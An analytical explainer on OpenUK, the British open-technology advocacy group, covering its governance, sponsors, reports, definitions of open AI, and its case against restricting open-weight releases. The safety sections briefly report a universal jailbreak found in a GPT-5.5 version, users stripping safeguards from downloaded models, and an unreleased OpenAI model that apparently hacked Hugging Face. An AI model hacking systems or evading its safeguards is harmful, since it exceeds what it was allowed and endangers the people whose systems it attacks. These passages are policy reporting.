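# OpenUK and its advocacy for open-source AI in British policy

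## Who runs OpenUK, who pays for it and what it produces

OpenUK is a non-profit company that represents people and businesses working with open technology in the United Kingdom. Open technology here means software, hardware designs, data and technical standards that their makers publish for others to use and build on. OpenUK now also includes artificial intelligence. It runs a conference, an awards scheme and training courses, publishes research, and lobbies ministers and officials. The European Commission's *OSS Country Intelligence Report UK* classes it as an "industry advocacy organisation", a fair label because it is something between a trade association and a pressure group. Amanda Brock, a technology lawyer, is its chief executive and spokesperson.

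On 4 July 2023 OpenUK's board agreed a new statement of the organisation's purpose. The statement, which is still on OpenUK's About page, covers open source software, open hardware, open data and open standards, but not AI. Two weeks later OpenUK was a partner in Meta's launch of Llama 2, a language model that anyone could download under a licence with some restrictions. In its July 2026 report, *AI Openness: 3 Years on From Llama 2*, OpenUK explains that its remit is broader than open source in the strict sense, and that the board decided unanimously to back the launch. Brock was blunter in an interview with Josh Bressers (2026), *Sovereignty, policy, and OpenUK with Amanda Brock*, saying "we're doing lots of AI because we don't have a choice these days". Developers also now download AI models under a licence, alter them and pass them on, much as they do with software, so a rule about who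 may publish a model affects people OpenUK already represented.

Someone who downloads an AI model mostly gets a very large file of numbers, called the model's weights. A large language model has billions of them, and training adjusts them until the model produces useful output. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers, as Anthropic does with Claude, sells access over the internet and can raise the price, turn a customer away or withdraw the model. A company that publishes the weights gives up that control, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately, train it further for their own purposes or remove behaviour that the developer put in, and the developer cannot recall the copies. A model whose weights anyone can download is an open-weight model, whatever its licence allows. Jennifer Barth, who leads OpenUK's research, writes in the conclusion of the July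 2026 report that access to weights permits experiment, adaptation and deployment, but gives no full view of the data, methods or decisions behind the model.

### Founding and leadership

OpenUK became a company on 16 February 2018, according to its entry in the official register, Companies House's *Company Overview for OPENUK (11209475)*. It is a private company limited by guarantee, without share capital, so it has no shareholders to pay dividends to. Instead, it has guarantors, who promise a fixed and usually nominal sum if the company fails. The first directors were Stuart Mackintosh and Martin Callinan. In a profile for an OpenUK photo exhibition (OpenUK, 2023), Mackintosh wrote that he founded OpenUK in 2014. He may have meant the idea or an informal group that preceded the company.

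On its home page in November 2019, OpenUK described itself as a membership organisation supporting the growth of open source software, hardware and data, with a launch at the House of Commons that September. This early purpose had nothing to do with AI. By 2021 OpenUK had adopted the wording it still uses, "UK leadership and global collaboration in open technology", and wanted open technology to be the norm in public services and business.

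Companies House's *People for OPENUK (11209475)* shows that Brock joined the board on 22 February 2019. She told Bressers in September 2026 that she had been at OpenUK for almost seven years, which suggests she started her present role in late 2019. OpenUK (2020) announced a new board in January 2020 and dates its current form from then.

By then Brock had worked as a lawyer for some 25 years, mainly in the technology sector. In 2008 she joined Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, expecting to stay three months, but she stayed five years and built its legal team. OW2's *Amanda Brock* (2025), a conference biography, lists her post there as general counsel. She also edited the second edition of *Open Source: Law, Policy and Practice* (2022). The OECD's *Amanda Brock* lists her advisory posts on a board for digital research infrastructure at UKRI, the public body that funds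 British research, and on the boards of four companies, including the open-source database firm FerretDB. OpenUK also lists a post on the Cabinet Office's Open Standards Board. Brock argues that governments need people who understand open source licensing. She has expertise in the subject, and she also belongs to the small group whose advice would be in demand if they agreed.

### Who it answers to

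The board sets strategy and appoints and removes senior executives. In a role description for new directors, OpenUK (2025) asked for people who had been tax resident in the UK for the previous twelve months and would serve unpaid for three years, attending up to ten meetings a year. Directors would scrutinise management and help raise money.

Eight new directors joined in November 2025, the first recruited through open applications. Zin Lwin (2025), in *Giving Thanks for our New Board Members*, reports that two sitting directors led the review of 73 valid applications against a list of skills the board lacked. The appointments brought the board, chaired by Martin Woodward, to sixteen directors, including Brock. A large volunteer structure below the board includes a Policy Advisory Board, a group of lawyers who respond to proposed legislation, ambassadors, and advisory boards on subjects from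 AI to space.

It is unclear whether OpenUK has members. It called itself a membership organisation in 2019, but its About page now says it does "not have Members" and is not "pay to play", meaning that companies cannot buy a seat. On its home page, however, OpenUK offers individual supporters a vote in board elections for a small monthly subscription, and Ian Burgess, a director since 2020, describes an elected board accountable to its membership. In describing the 2025 recruitment, Lwin mentions applications, a skills matrix and a selection, but no vote. The 2021 About page described the directors as "accountable to the company as guarantors", which reads as though the directors and the guarantors were the same people. If that still holds, the board is legally accountable largely to itself.

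OpenUK offers ministers a "cohesive voice" for the country's open technology community. The volunteers and staff who provide it are self-selected. Many are experts, but the developers and firms OpenUK speaks for did not elect them.

In 2025 OpenUK added an international counterpart, OpenHQ, to bring together communities abroad, particularly in India, to work on international policy. OpenHQ's ambassadors must live outside the UK. It is unclear how separate the two organisations are. Brock runs both and called OpenHQ a "second brand" in the Bressers interview, and the July 2026 report carries both names but only OpenUK's company number.

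### The money

OpenUK describes three kinds of company support on its funding page: general sponsors, who pay each year towards its basic costs; sponsors of particular projects or of the conference; and partners who lend rooms or web services. It also receives grants and individual donations, and carries out commissioned research. The July 2026 report lists six general sponsors, without amounts: Arm, GitHub, Google, Linaro, Microsoft and Red Hat.

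Total income is harder to establish. The last accounts on the register run to 28 February 2025. CorpSignals' *Openuk*, a commercial data page, gives no income figure and lists current assets as £249,339 in one place and about £100,000 in another. It puts the staff at three or four. These figures are too unreliable to depend on, but they suggest that OpenUK is small enough for the loss of one large sponsor to hurt it.

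OpenUK's sponsors may influence what it argues, but they do not all want the same thing from AI policy. Google sells access to its closed Gemini models, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's closed models through its cloud service. A rule that restricted downloadable rivals could help both, although both also publish the weights of some of their own models. Red Hat makes its money by supporting open source software. Arm designs processors and Linaro develops open source software for them, so both benefit when more models run on more kinds of machine. Microsoft also owns GitHub, the website where programmers store and share code, so one corporate group accounts for two of the six sponsors named here.

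OpenUK publishes some criticism that a mouthpiece for its sponsors would be unlikely to publish. In the July 2026 report, Brock dismisses the largest closed systems as "bloated models being offered today at unsustainable rates". In the same report, OpenUK researcher Karan Saini examines Lightwell, a subscription service that repairs security flaws in open source software. It is run by IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, which the report lists as a sponsor. Saini credits Red Hat for promising to send the repairs back to the original projects, but warns that schemes of this type serve paying customers first on software everyone relies on.

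The report's main advice to Britain suits the sponsors. Brock argues against spending public money on new large models and for backing the tools built around models, most of which are hosted on GitHub. Google and Microsoft would face no new British competitor, and GitHub would host the additional tools. Brock's own reason is that Britain cannot match American or Chinese spending, and the fit with the sponsors' interests does not by itself prove that they influenced her advice. The board's structure is a stronger reason for concern. Directors who must supervise the management must also help to raise its funds, and the chair has come from a sponsor before: Digiworld's *OpenUK strengthens world leading Board with six new appointments* records the arrival of Andrew Wafaa of Arm, who sat on the board from April 2023 to September 2024.

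No payment from Meta to OpenUK is documented, and the Llama 2 partnership is not evidence of one. OpenUK's account of the partnership mentions no payment. It attributes part of Llama's success to Meta's heavy spending on marketing and policy, including "many reports being commissioned across tech policy organisations", but does not identify OpenUK as a recipient. Meta is not among OpenUK's general sponsors for 2026, though that does not rule out project funding in another year.

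### The State of Open reports

OpenUK's main product, apart from events, is a series of reports called *State of Open*. The first AI edition came out in July 2023, the month Llama 2 launched. OpenUK published two more in 2025, in February and July, then one for the Delhi AI summit in February 2026 and the three-year retrospective in July 2026.

Brock, Barth and Saini wrote the retrospective. Barth is OpenUK's chief research officer and also heads research at Symmetry Research, an outside firm that sells studies of technology and society. The report presents interviews with founders, officials and engineers as case studies, alongside essays by invited contributors. OpenUK chose the interviewees for their experience, so the interviews show how firms use open models but not how common the interviewees' views are. The literature review covers 29 reports, from GitHub and Microsoft as well as the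 OECD, Stanford and Mozilla. OpenUK also uses surveys in its wider research. For instance, it polled opinion on AI in October 2023, and the 2026 report invites readers to take a new survey on the economic value of open source.

The statistics come mainly from Runa Capital, a venture capital firm. Every day, its software collects data on each GitHub repository (a project's store of code and files) that has at least 1,000 stars, which are bookmarks that users add with one click. Runa assigns each repository to a country by running the location its owner typed into a profile through Google's mapping service. OpenUK publishes the method, including the limits of stars as a measure.

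The results need careful reading, because OpenUK's 2026 report gives two headline counts of British AI repositories with 1,000 or more stars. The conclusion has the number rising from 83 in 2023 to 184 in 2026, while the executive summary puts it at 161. Both counts come from the data chapter, where 161 appears in a snapshot by country and 184 in a three-year comparison a page later.

| AI repositories with 1,000+ stars | 2023 | 2026, three-year comparison | Growth | 2026, country snapshot |
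|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 83 | 184 | 122% | 161 |
| Germany | 95 | 147 | 55% | 125 |
| France | 45 | 97 | 116% | 85 |
| India | 29 | 77 | 166% | 67 |
| All repositories | 2,159 | 4,806 | 123% | not given |

Every country's figure is between 13% and 18% higher in the comparison than in the snapshot, so the gap is most likely due to a different collection date or a different rule for what counts as an AI project. OpenUK does not explain the gap. Britain ranks third in both, ahead of Germany and far behind the United States and China, with about one repository for every seven American ones.

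British repositories only kept pace with the total, growing by 122% while the total grew by 123%, so Britain's share was 3.8% in both 2023 and 2026. Britain overtook Germany because Germany's count grew more slowly than the total. The report also puts Britain's share at 7.06% of the 2,279 repositories "attributed to national locations". That total is exactly the sum for the seven countries listed in the report, so the percentage is Britain's share of those countries' repositories, not the world's.

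A stronger claim in the report is that Britain does particularly well in agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks in several steps. Britain again ranks third, with 27 of the 591 agent repositories whose location is known. Among the same six leading countries, however, it has 7.1% of all AI repositories and 5.9% of the agentic ones, so its position in agents is, if anything, weaker. The claim relies on two famous projects, AutoGPT and OpenClaw. OpenClaw tops the list of British AI repositories with 382,103 stars, but it cannot be in the British agentic data, where all the projects together have 387,366 stars and AutoGPT alone has 185,433. OpenUK appears to have counted OpenClaw as British in one table but not in the other.

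Even an accurate count of GitHub stars would leave much out. Stars measure attention, as OpenUK itself warns, and a project can gain attention within days. An agent project called superpowers has 248,687 stars and 36 contributors, while langchain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, has 141,219 stars and 3,573 contributors. Companies publish most models on another site, Hugging Face, which holds no data on location, and Chinese developers use GitHub less than Western ones do. These omissions affect how Britain compares with other countries. The abstract for Brock's talk at OW2's 2025 conference says Britain was slipping behind France in "open source AI", yet Britain was well ahead of France on star counts in both 2023 and 2026. The counts are decent evidence that British developers build popular tools around AI, but no evidence of who makes the models and very little of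 who uses them.

The rest of the report has errors too. According to the summary, the number of GitHub repositories with 1,000 stars has grown fivefold since 2020, but in the data chapter that growth is for all AI projects on the site, most of which have hardly any stars. The press release for *AI Openness Report* (Lwin, 2026) sets the threshold for agentic projects at 100 stars, while the report sets it at 1,000. The literature review attributes the export controls that cut off foreign users of two Anthropic models in June 2026 to the UK government, but other chapters correctly attribute them to the US government. Brock admits in her introduction that events were still moving when the report was published and that OpenUK should "possibly" have waited. The report's figures are worth using only after they have been checked against its own tables.

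### State of Open Con

OpenUK's reports reach officials and journalists. It also runs a conference for its own community, State of Open Con, which began in London in 2023 and was held there again in 2024 and 2025. Brock opened the 2024 conference, held on 6 and 7 February, with a talk on the future of open source. Linux Magazine's *Building Open Technology Skills at SOOCon24* lists "AI openness" among its subjects, along with software, hardware, data and standards. The plenary sessions drew on large American firms as well as British ones. VMblog's *The conference that brings the Bay Area Tech leaders to London* (2024) names Google, Amazon's cloud division AWS, GitHub and Stability AI, the London company known for its downloadable image generator Stable Diffusion. Google and GitHub are also among the general sponsors OpenUK named in 2026.

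OpenUK scheduled its 2025 event for 4 and 5 February on London's South Bank, and its publicity listed AI first among the challenges on the programme (OpenUK, 2024). In 2026 it replaced the single London event with smaller ones around the country. It advertised the Edinburgh meeting as a chance to meet Scotland's AI talent.

The large-format event is due to return to London in 2027, with 1,000 people, eight tracks, more than 200 speakers and at least 50 partners in the exhibition space. OpenUK forecast the same four numbers for 2025, so they reflect the size of event it hopes for rather than recorded attendance.

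## What OpenUK means by "open" in AI

OpenUK calls software open source only if its licence lets anyone use it for any purpose. It takes this test from the Open Source Initiative, an American non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition and approves the licences that meet it. Clause 5 of the definition forbids discrimination against persons or groups, so a licence that excludes a single company fails. Clause 6 forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour, so a licence that bans military use also fails, whatever the motive.

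OpenUK is this strict for practical reasons. Developers alter each other's code and pass it on, and OpenUK sees this chain as the core of open source's value. A limit set by one developer binds everyone further along, including people with uses the first developer never imagined. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source* gives the example of Linux, whose core code ended up in medical devices, aircraft and rockets. OpenUK also warned a House of Lords committee in 2023, in its *written evidence (LLM0115)*, that a company releasing a language model with commercial restrictions may keep long-term control of the market around it.

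OpenUK uses the term "open innovation" for technology that its owner shares publicly but with restrictions. In its evidence to the Lords, it classed open innovation as proprietary and added that proprietary code "can be open or closed". The term also appeared in Meta's publicity, in a joint statement signed by OpenUK and other supporters of Llama 2 that endorsed "an open innovation approach to AI". An open-weight model may be released under an open source licence or a restrictive one.

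AI openness is the widest term and treats openness as a matter of degree. In its July 2026 report, OpenUK links its use of the term to a change of language around the Paris AI summit of February 2025, but it had already adopted the term by July 2023. Brock wrote that month, in the introduction to OpenUK's *State of Open* (2023), that the report's name had changed from "Open Source AI" to "AI Openness" during the writing. There was no agreed definition of open source AI at the time, and she wanted to cover data, hardware and standards as well as software.

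### Four models and their licences

The terms are easier to judge against real licences. Falcon is a language model from the United Arab Emirates, and DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3 come from Chinese companies. Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard licences that the Open Source Initiative approves.

| Model | Licence | Main limits on users or uses | OpenUK's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon (2023) | Apache 2.0, according to OpenUK | None | Open source |
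| Llama 2 (2023) | Meta's own | Very large companies; training rival models; a list of banned uses | Open innovation |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | MIT | None | Open-weight |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Moonshot AI's own | Larger businesses that sell access to models | Open-weight |

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* is free of charge and allows copying, alteration and commercial use, but it does not meet the Open Source Definition. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta can refuse. At launch, this appeared to rule out Snapchat, which had 750 million monthly users according to Fortune (2023). The licence also forbids using the model or its output to improve any large language model outside the Llama family. A separate use policy bans many activities, including military work, operating critical infrastructure, spam and fraud. The licence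 describes the model as "proprietary", as OpenUK did.

The 700 million rule applies only to user numbers in the calendar month before Llama 2's release, so a company below the threshold in June 2023 could grow to any size without asking Meta. Both sides of the argument misread this. OpenUK's press release described the rule as a cap that a growing service would one day hit, and Stefano Maffulli, then head of the Open Source Initiative, warned that it would catch a start-up that grew as big as Amazon. The rule still breaks clause 5 because it discriminates against particular companies, but it threatened new firms much less than either side supposed.

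Kimi K3 has the kind of rule that people mistakenly thought Llama 2 had. Its developer, Moonshot AI, requires a separate agreement from any business that sells access to language models if its group's total revenue, not just revenue from K3, exceeds $20 million in any twelve consecutive months. A business that passes that threshold loses its right to use the model commercially until it has an agreement. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must also display the name "Kimi K3". Companies that use the model only internally are exempt from both conditions.

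K3 is therefore open innovation by OpenUK's test, like Llama 2. OpenUK calls it open-weight, but the summary of its 2026 report discusses the Kimi models under the heading "China now leads open source AI", and Brock writes of American export controls driving users to "China's open source". Timing may explain part of this. OpenUK dated its report 23 July 2026, when Moonshot had only promised to release the weights, according to Krywko (2026) in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot published them on 27 July. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credits Moonshot with consistently writing "open weight" and not claiming to be open source.

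In 2023 OpenUK declared Falcon open source because of its licence alone, without asking whether its developer had shared the training data. By that standard, DeepSeek's R1 would also be open source because it has an MIT licence, but OpenUK calls it open-weight and mentions criticism that DeepSeek withheld the data. OpenUK seems to have raised its standard between the two decisions without announcing it.

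R1 also raises a problem for OpenUK's account of Llama 2. OpenUK says DeepSeek built R1 by "distilling" existing models, including Llama 2, which means training it on their output, and presents this as a classic example of open source at work. But Llama 2's licence prohibited this use, which Meta has allowed, with attribution, only for Llama 3.1 and later versions. If OpenUK's history is right, one of the best results of opening Llama depended on DeepSeek ignoring the licence that OpenUK had welcomed.

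### The launch of Llama 2

The first Llama was for researchers only, until someone leaked it. OpenUK supported the launch of Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, and has since said that it was the only open technology organisation to do so. In its press release for the launch, OpenUK (2023) quoted Brock calling the board's unanimous decision a "no-brainer". OpenUK also stated in the release that the licence would fail the Open Source Definition and that nobody should officially describe the model as open source.

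Brock defended the release that week in *For AI, Meta's release of Llama 2 is a game changer*, published in TheArticle. Few organisations could afford to train a large language model, so developers outside a handful of American and Chinese companies had nothing to learn on or build with. Llama 2 gave them a model they could use legally. She counted the use policy in its favour because it previewed rules that governments were likely to want, and she asked for the training data and the "recipe" to be released next. Her position is coherent, although she praises a restriction on use as a source of trust while holding that any such restriction disqualifies a licence from being open source.

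Open source advocates mostly agreed with her about the licence but objected to Meta calling Llama 2 open source. Vaughan-Nichols (2023), in *Meta can call Llama 2 open source as much as it likes*, quoted Meta's AI staff describing the model as "the next generation of our open source LLM" and accused the company of "open source washing". This practice, usually called open washing, means calling something open source when its licence restricts who may use it or for what. The Open Source Initiative welcomed wider access to the model but asked Meta to correct its description. The head of the Software Freedom Conservancy, an American charity that defends free software, said that Meta had drafted the licence without public comment and that the licence's ban on spam might cover an ordinary mass email.

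OpenUK's own labelling was accurate from the first day, but it was less careful about the labelling used by its partner, Meta. It later told the Lords committee that Meta's website clearly described Llama 2 as open innovation and did not claim it was open source. That may have been true of the page OpenUK cited, but by then Meta's staff had publicly called the model open source and the Open Source Initiative had objected. In 2026 OpenUK acknowledged that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, had announced the model as open source at launch. Hearing about that in 2023 would have helped the committee, which was trying to learn what "open source" meant in AI.

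Brock hoped the release would be the first of many steps. Meta did loosen its rule on training other models, but the Open Source Initiative complains in *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that later versions of the licence shut out people in the European Union. According to OpenUK, all the models from Meta's new AI division up to July 2026 were closed. The stronger evidence for her view is that other companies, such as DeepSeek, went on to publish capable models on less restrictive terms than Meta's.

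The Open Source Initiative has no trade mark on "open source", so nobody can sue over open washing as such, and critics have to rely on embarrassment. In 2026 Brock extended the charge to governments, writing that a state would be open washing if it published technology as open source but barred users in rival countries.

### A definition for AI, and why OpenUK moved away from it

Clauses 5 and 6 apply to a licence, which gives little information about how a developer made a model. Source code is enough for a programmer to understand and change ordinary software, but a programmer cannot tell from a model's weights what data it was trained on. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative therefore published a separate Open Source AI Definition. It requires developers to let people use, study, modify and share the system, and to release the weights, the training code and enough information about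 the training data for others to build an equivalent.

OpenUK argues that this definition failed to win support. It found that 25 organisations (including Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser) and 170 individuals had endorsed the definition on the Open Source Initiative's website. It says that few of them were developers and many had helped to write the definition. It counts five models that have passed validation. Llama, R1 and the models of the French company Mistral do not meet the definition.

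Thin support among developers is a more serious weakness than the small number of passes, since the older definition owes its authority to the programmers who adopted it. Few systems pass mainly because companies disclose little about their data, and any strict standard, good or bad, would have the same result. Still, a category with five known members is of limited use to a minister drafting policy for the whole field.

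The Open Source Initiative still defends its AI definition in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026). It accepts that open weights free users from dependence on one supplier, but argues that without the data and code those users inherit the original developer's choices and cannot fully audit or repair them. It cites Hugging Face figures showing that about 200 models, or 0.01% of the total, account for nearly half of all downloads, so a hidden flaw in one of them could spread widely. It also rejects the charge that the definition caused confusion over Llama, whose licence had already failed the older test.

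OpenUK prefers to judge the openness of each part of a model separately. It cites an index begun by Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse at Radboud University in the Netherlands, which rates 14 components of a model as open, partially open or closed. By July 2026 the index covered 123 models. The most open were mainly research projects, such as BLOOM and OLMo 3. Llama and Mistral ranked well below them, as did Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba.

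For R1, the European Open Source AI Index, as it is now called, lists:

- **Licence:** MIT for R1, according to DeepSeek, although the base model underneath has a separate model licence.
- **Architecture:** described in a fair amount of detail in the base model's technical report.
- **Training data:** nothing in the R1 paper about the data for either stage of training, and no datasheet.
- **Documentation:** a basic summary that omits intended uses, biases and risks.
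- **Access:** available as a package to download and through several online services.

A developer choosing a model learns much more from details of its licence, weights and data than from the word "open". A hospital that has to run a model privately can concentrate on the licence and the weights, while a researcher studying bias will care most about the data.

Single scores are less helpful. Stanford University's transparency index, which OpenUK groups with these measures, gave DeepSeek 32 out of 100 in December 2025. The average was 41, and IBM had the top score of 95. One of the 100 indicators is whether a company discloses the name of the program it uses to collect web pages. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* records the name as undisclosed and notes that a question about it on GitHub had gone unanswered. The index rates what companies reveal, whether or not they publish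 weights, so DeepSeek could let anyone run R1 and still score below average.

### Why the words matter in European law

The open-source label carries a legal advantage under the EU AI Act. As adopted in 2024, the Act exempts AI systems released under free and open source licences, unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the requirement to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The exemption for general-purpose models is narrower. Their developers need not prepare the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies building on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. This exemption does not cover the most powerful models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

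To qualify, a model must have a licence that allows people to access, use, modify and distribute it, and the developer must publish the weights with information on the model's architecture and use. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that set limits based on user numbers or require a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Terms like Llama 2's would fail, and K3's very probably would too. R1's licence would pass even though DeepSeek withheld the training data. The European test is close to the old Open Source Definition and easier to meet than the new AI definition.

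OpenUK largely foresaw this. In 2023 it told the Lords that the draft Act's exception would probably follow the recognised definition and so leave out models such as Llama 2. It complained that regulators generally treated everything downloadable alike, which it compared to applying one law to lorries, cars and bicycles, and suggested that the law might offer different benefits for different degrees of openness. Under the present Act, a company needs a yes or no answer on whether its model qualifies for the exception. A graded law would suit OpenUK's preference for scoring components, but someone would have to decide how far a generous licence can make up for missing data.

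OpenUK has never liked the Act as a whole. Brock called the Commission's approach "prescriptive and controlling" in 2023, and the 2026 report describes the Act as dense and much criticised. It suggests that the Act, like the Open Source AI Definition, may have come too early. The report also says the Act gives open source providers "reduced liability". This is misleading because the concession for models mainly spares them paperwork.

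On 7 May 2026 the EU's member states and Parliament reached a political agreement to simplify the Act. According to OpenUK, the agreement postpones the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, to 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products to August 2028. OpenUK concludes that it "remains unclear whether the Act will be enforced". That doubt is more reasonable for high-risk systems than for general-purpose models, which are OpenUK's main concern. The duties on developers of those models took effect in August 2025, and the Act's original timetable allowed the Commission to start fining them in August 2026.

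## The argument against restricting open models, and the objections

A release restriction is any rule that forbids, delays or sets conditions on publishing a model's weights. A light one might require a developer to send its safety test results to the government before publication. A heavier one would let officials hold back a model that failed the tests, and a licensing scheme would stop companies from developing or publishing advanced models without permission. Such rules usually cover closed models too, but they matter more to a developer that publishes weights, because it cannot recall them, so a regulator has to decide before they are published.

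Britain had no such rule in 2023, though some of the largest companies liked the idea. OpenAI had backed licences for advanced systems that July. According to Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, most of the big American developers, including Meta, signed a non-binding agreement at the Bletchley summit in November to let governments test their models before release. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) then proposed making tests compulsory for the riskiest models.

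In written evidence to the House of Lords inquiry, dated 13 November 2023, OpenUK asked for light regulation based on general principles. It argued that most of the necessary law already existed, because the law governs what people do with technology, and that a code of conduct could handle much of the rest. Under its proposal, users in finance and health care would face stricter duties than those in general commerce, and legal benefits and liability might vary with how open a model was. OpenUK expected some models to stay closed and saw "room for each".

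OpenUK's evidence does not mention licensing or tests before release. It did not answer the committee's question about which rules would work in practice and when in a model's life to apply them. Readers have to infer its opposition to release restrictions from its general case for openness. OpenUK advised Britain to look to the American approach on opening weights, but did not explain which part of that approach it admired. Two weeks earlier, President Biden had ordered developers of the most powerful systems to share test results before release.

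### Power in a few firms

OpenUK feared that a few companies would hold technology that everyone else must pay for and may not inspect or change. It expected complicated rules to make this worse, because only the largest companies could afford to comply. Ben Brooks of Stability AI told the Lords committee that past inaction on competition had produced "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers". The committee cited an estimate that a leading model could cost between $600 million and $3 billion to develop within three years.

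At those prices few companies can train a leading model, whether or not they publish it. Jennifer Barth accepts this in OpenUK's July 2026 report, calling the model layer "highly concentrated". Openness gives more power to users than to would-be developers. A customer unhappy with one supplier can have another run the same open-weight model. Tom Wilkinson, the Scottish government's chief data officer, values this freedom but told OpenUK that it may mean accepting a weaker model. He also wants assurance that cloud companies will not wrap open models in their own technology and make them hard to move.

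The warning about large companies writing the rules applies to both camps. The committee noted that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had one lobbying forum, while Meta and IBM backed another that favoured openness. How much a test would hurt small companies depends on where the government sets the threshold. Most British start-ups build on other people's models, so they would not have to take a test that applied only to the most capable models. They could still lose out if the test stopped someone from publishing the model they wanted to build on.

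### Many eyes, and no recall

OpenUK lists the programmers' saying that "many eyes make bugs shallow" among the benefits of open source. Its example is Log4Shell, a security flaw found in 2021, which it calls "Shell4J". OpenUK complained that some closed products went unrepaired because their makers had not disclosed that they contained the faulty component. But the component was open source, and the flaw had been in public code for years before anyone reported it, so openness helped more with repairing the flaw than with finding it.

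The saying fits AI models less well. A programmer can find a bug by reading the code, but nobody can find what makes a model give dangerous advice by reading its billions of weights. Releasing the weights still helps research, because outsiders can test a model, retrain it and study its internal activity far more extensively with a downloaded copy than through a company's website.

James Drayson goes further in OpenUK's 2026 report. He runs Locai Labs, a British company that adapts open-weight models for customers, and he argues that communities audit open models while closed ones go unaudited. That is too strong, because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has examined several closed ones. The same report describes how AISI found a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past a model's safeguards, in an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5.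 A few official testers are no substitute for thousands of independent ones, but they tested this model before its public release, when OpenAI could still change it.

People who prefer the faulty version of an open-weight model can keep using it after a fix is released. Google DeepMind told the committee that users can get round any safeguard on an openly available model and that the spread of its capabilities is "irreversible". The committee added that there is no central register showing where a released model came from. Software maintainers cannot control old copies either, but most people running faulty software want the repair, while someone using a model to write malware does not.

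Two passages in OpenUK's 2026 report support opposite conclusions about whether openness improves security. After OpenAI disclosed that one of its unreleased models had hacked Hugging Face, the site's co-founder Thomas Wolf complained that defenders could not examine the model, and said open models were becoming more secure than closed ones. Karan Saini, however, describes security companies sharing software fixes privately before publishing them, because attackers can turn a published fix into a working attack within hours. He calls the reasoning "not obviously wrong". If publishing software fixes promptly now sometimes helps attackers, OpenUK cannot simply apply the old saying to AI.

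### What the Llama leak proved

The first Llama model leaked in early March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. To OpenUK, the leak showed that developers who could never have afforded to train such a model could improve it surprisingly quickly. A Google employee warned in a memo, which also leaked, that the company had no "moat" to protect its lead. OpenUK also took the Llama leak as evidence that bad actors generally get hold of new technology anyway, and concluded that the risks of opening up language models are "largely the same as for closed systems".

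The committee cited the same leak in its discussion of terrorism. Users of the web forum 4chan had reportedly taken two weeks to turn Llama into chatbots that produced hate speech, and had evaded takedown notices. They could do this because they had the weights, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that open and closed models carry the same risks.

The leak is also weak evidence that barriers fail, because Meta had given copies to outside researchers, any of whom could pass one on. Far fewer people can leak a model whose weights stay on the company's own servers, and OpenUK offers no example of anyone stealing one. The committee did accept that hackers, spies or disgruntled staff might one day steal such a model.

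A better test of whether bad actors get access anyway is how long they must wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The research group Epoch AI estimated a longer gap for cybersecurity in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). OpenUK wrote in July that Kimi K3 appeared to match the best frontier models, although the ranking it cited put K3 fourth.

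A gap this short helps OpenUK's case in one respect, because keeping a particular model closed will not keep its abilities out of circulation for long. A British rule would do little to stop them spreading. The leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and Raschka put the best American open-weight model, from Amazon, about six months behind. Britain could order websites to remove a Chinese model, but people would still find copies, as they did with Llama. British developers would bear most of the burden of the rule.

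But a delay of a few months can help defenders a lot. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could carry out a simulated attack on a company's network from start to finish without human help. Anthropic gave only a selected group access to the model from April 2026. If a downloadable model with similar skills follows six or seven months later, the group has that long to find and repair weaknesses. Governments also get a warning, since tests on today's closed models indicate what anyone may be able to download next year.

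The short gap also weakens an older argument that open models are too weak to do much harm. Viscount Camrose, then the minister for AI, told the committee in 2023 that if open models could stay at their current level, "we would be very much in favour of it". He was worried about the next generation, and several generations have come out since.

### Laws on use

OpenUK wants the law to deal with how people use a model. Platformer explains this position with the example of a newly invented hammer. A government could require every buyer to get a licence, or it could let anyone buy a hammer and prosecute those who commit assault with one. Under the second approach, more people build things, and most of them never use the hammer to hurt anyone.

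This works well for known businesses. A bank that uses a model to reject loan applications answers to its regulator whether the model is open or closed. It is much weaker when the police cannot find the user. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that fights child abuse images online, has warned that offenders can legally download software and use it offline to make such images "with no opportunity for detection", as the committee reported. The images are already illegal. A company running a closed image generator can refuse requests and report users, while the developer of a downloaded one may never learn how it was used.

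Safeguards inside an open-weight model do not solve this, because users can train them away. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by a large group of researchers led by Yoshua Bengio, credits open weights with helping research and less wealthy organisations, but warns that users can remove the safeguards more easily than on closed models and run the modified models where nobody is monitoring them.

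Developers can even weaken the safeguards by accident. Locai Labs, a small firm, told OpenUK that when it first trained a Qwen model on Welsh, the model's Welsh improved but its results on mathematics, science and safety tests fell by around 50%. The company now mixes the new material with text generated by the original model, which it says preserves the earlier abilities.

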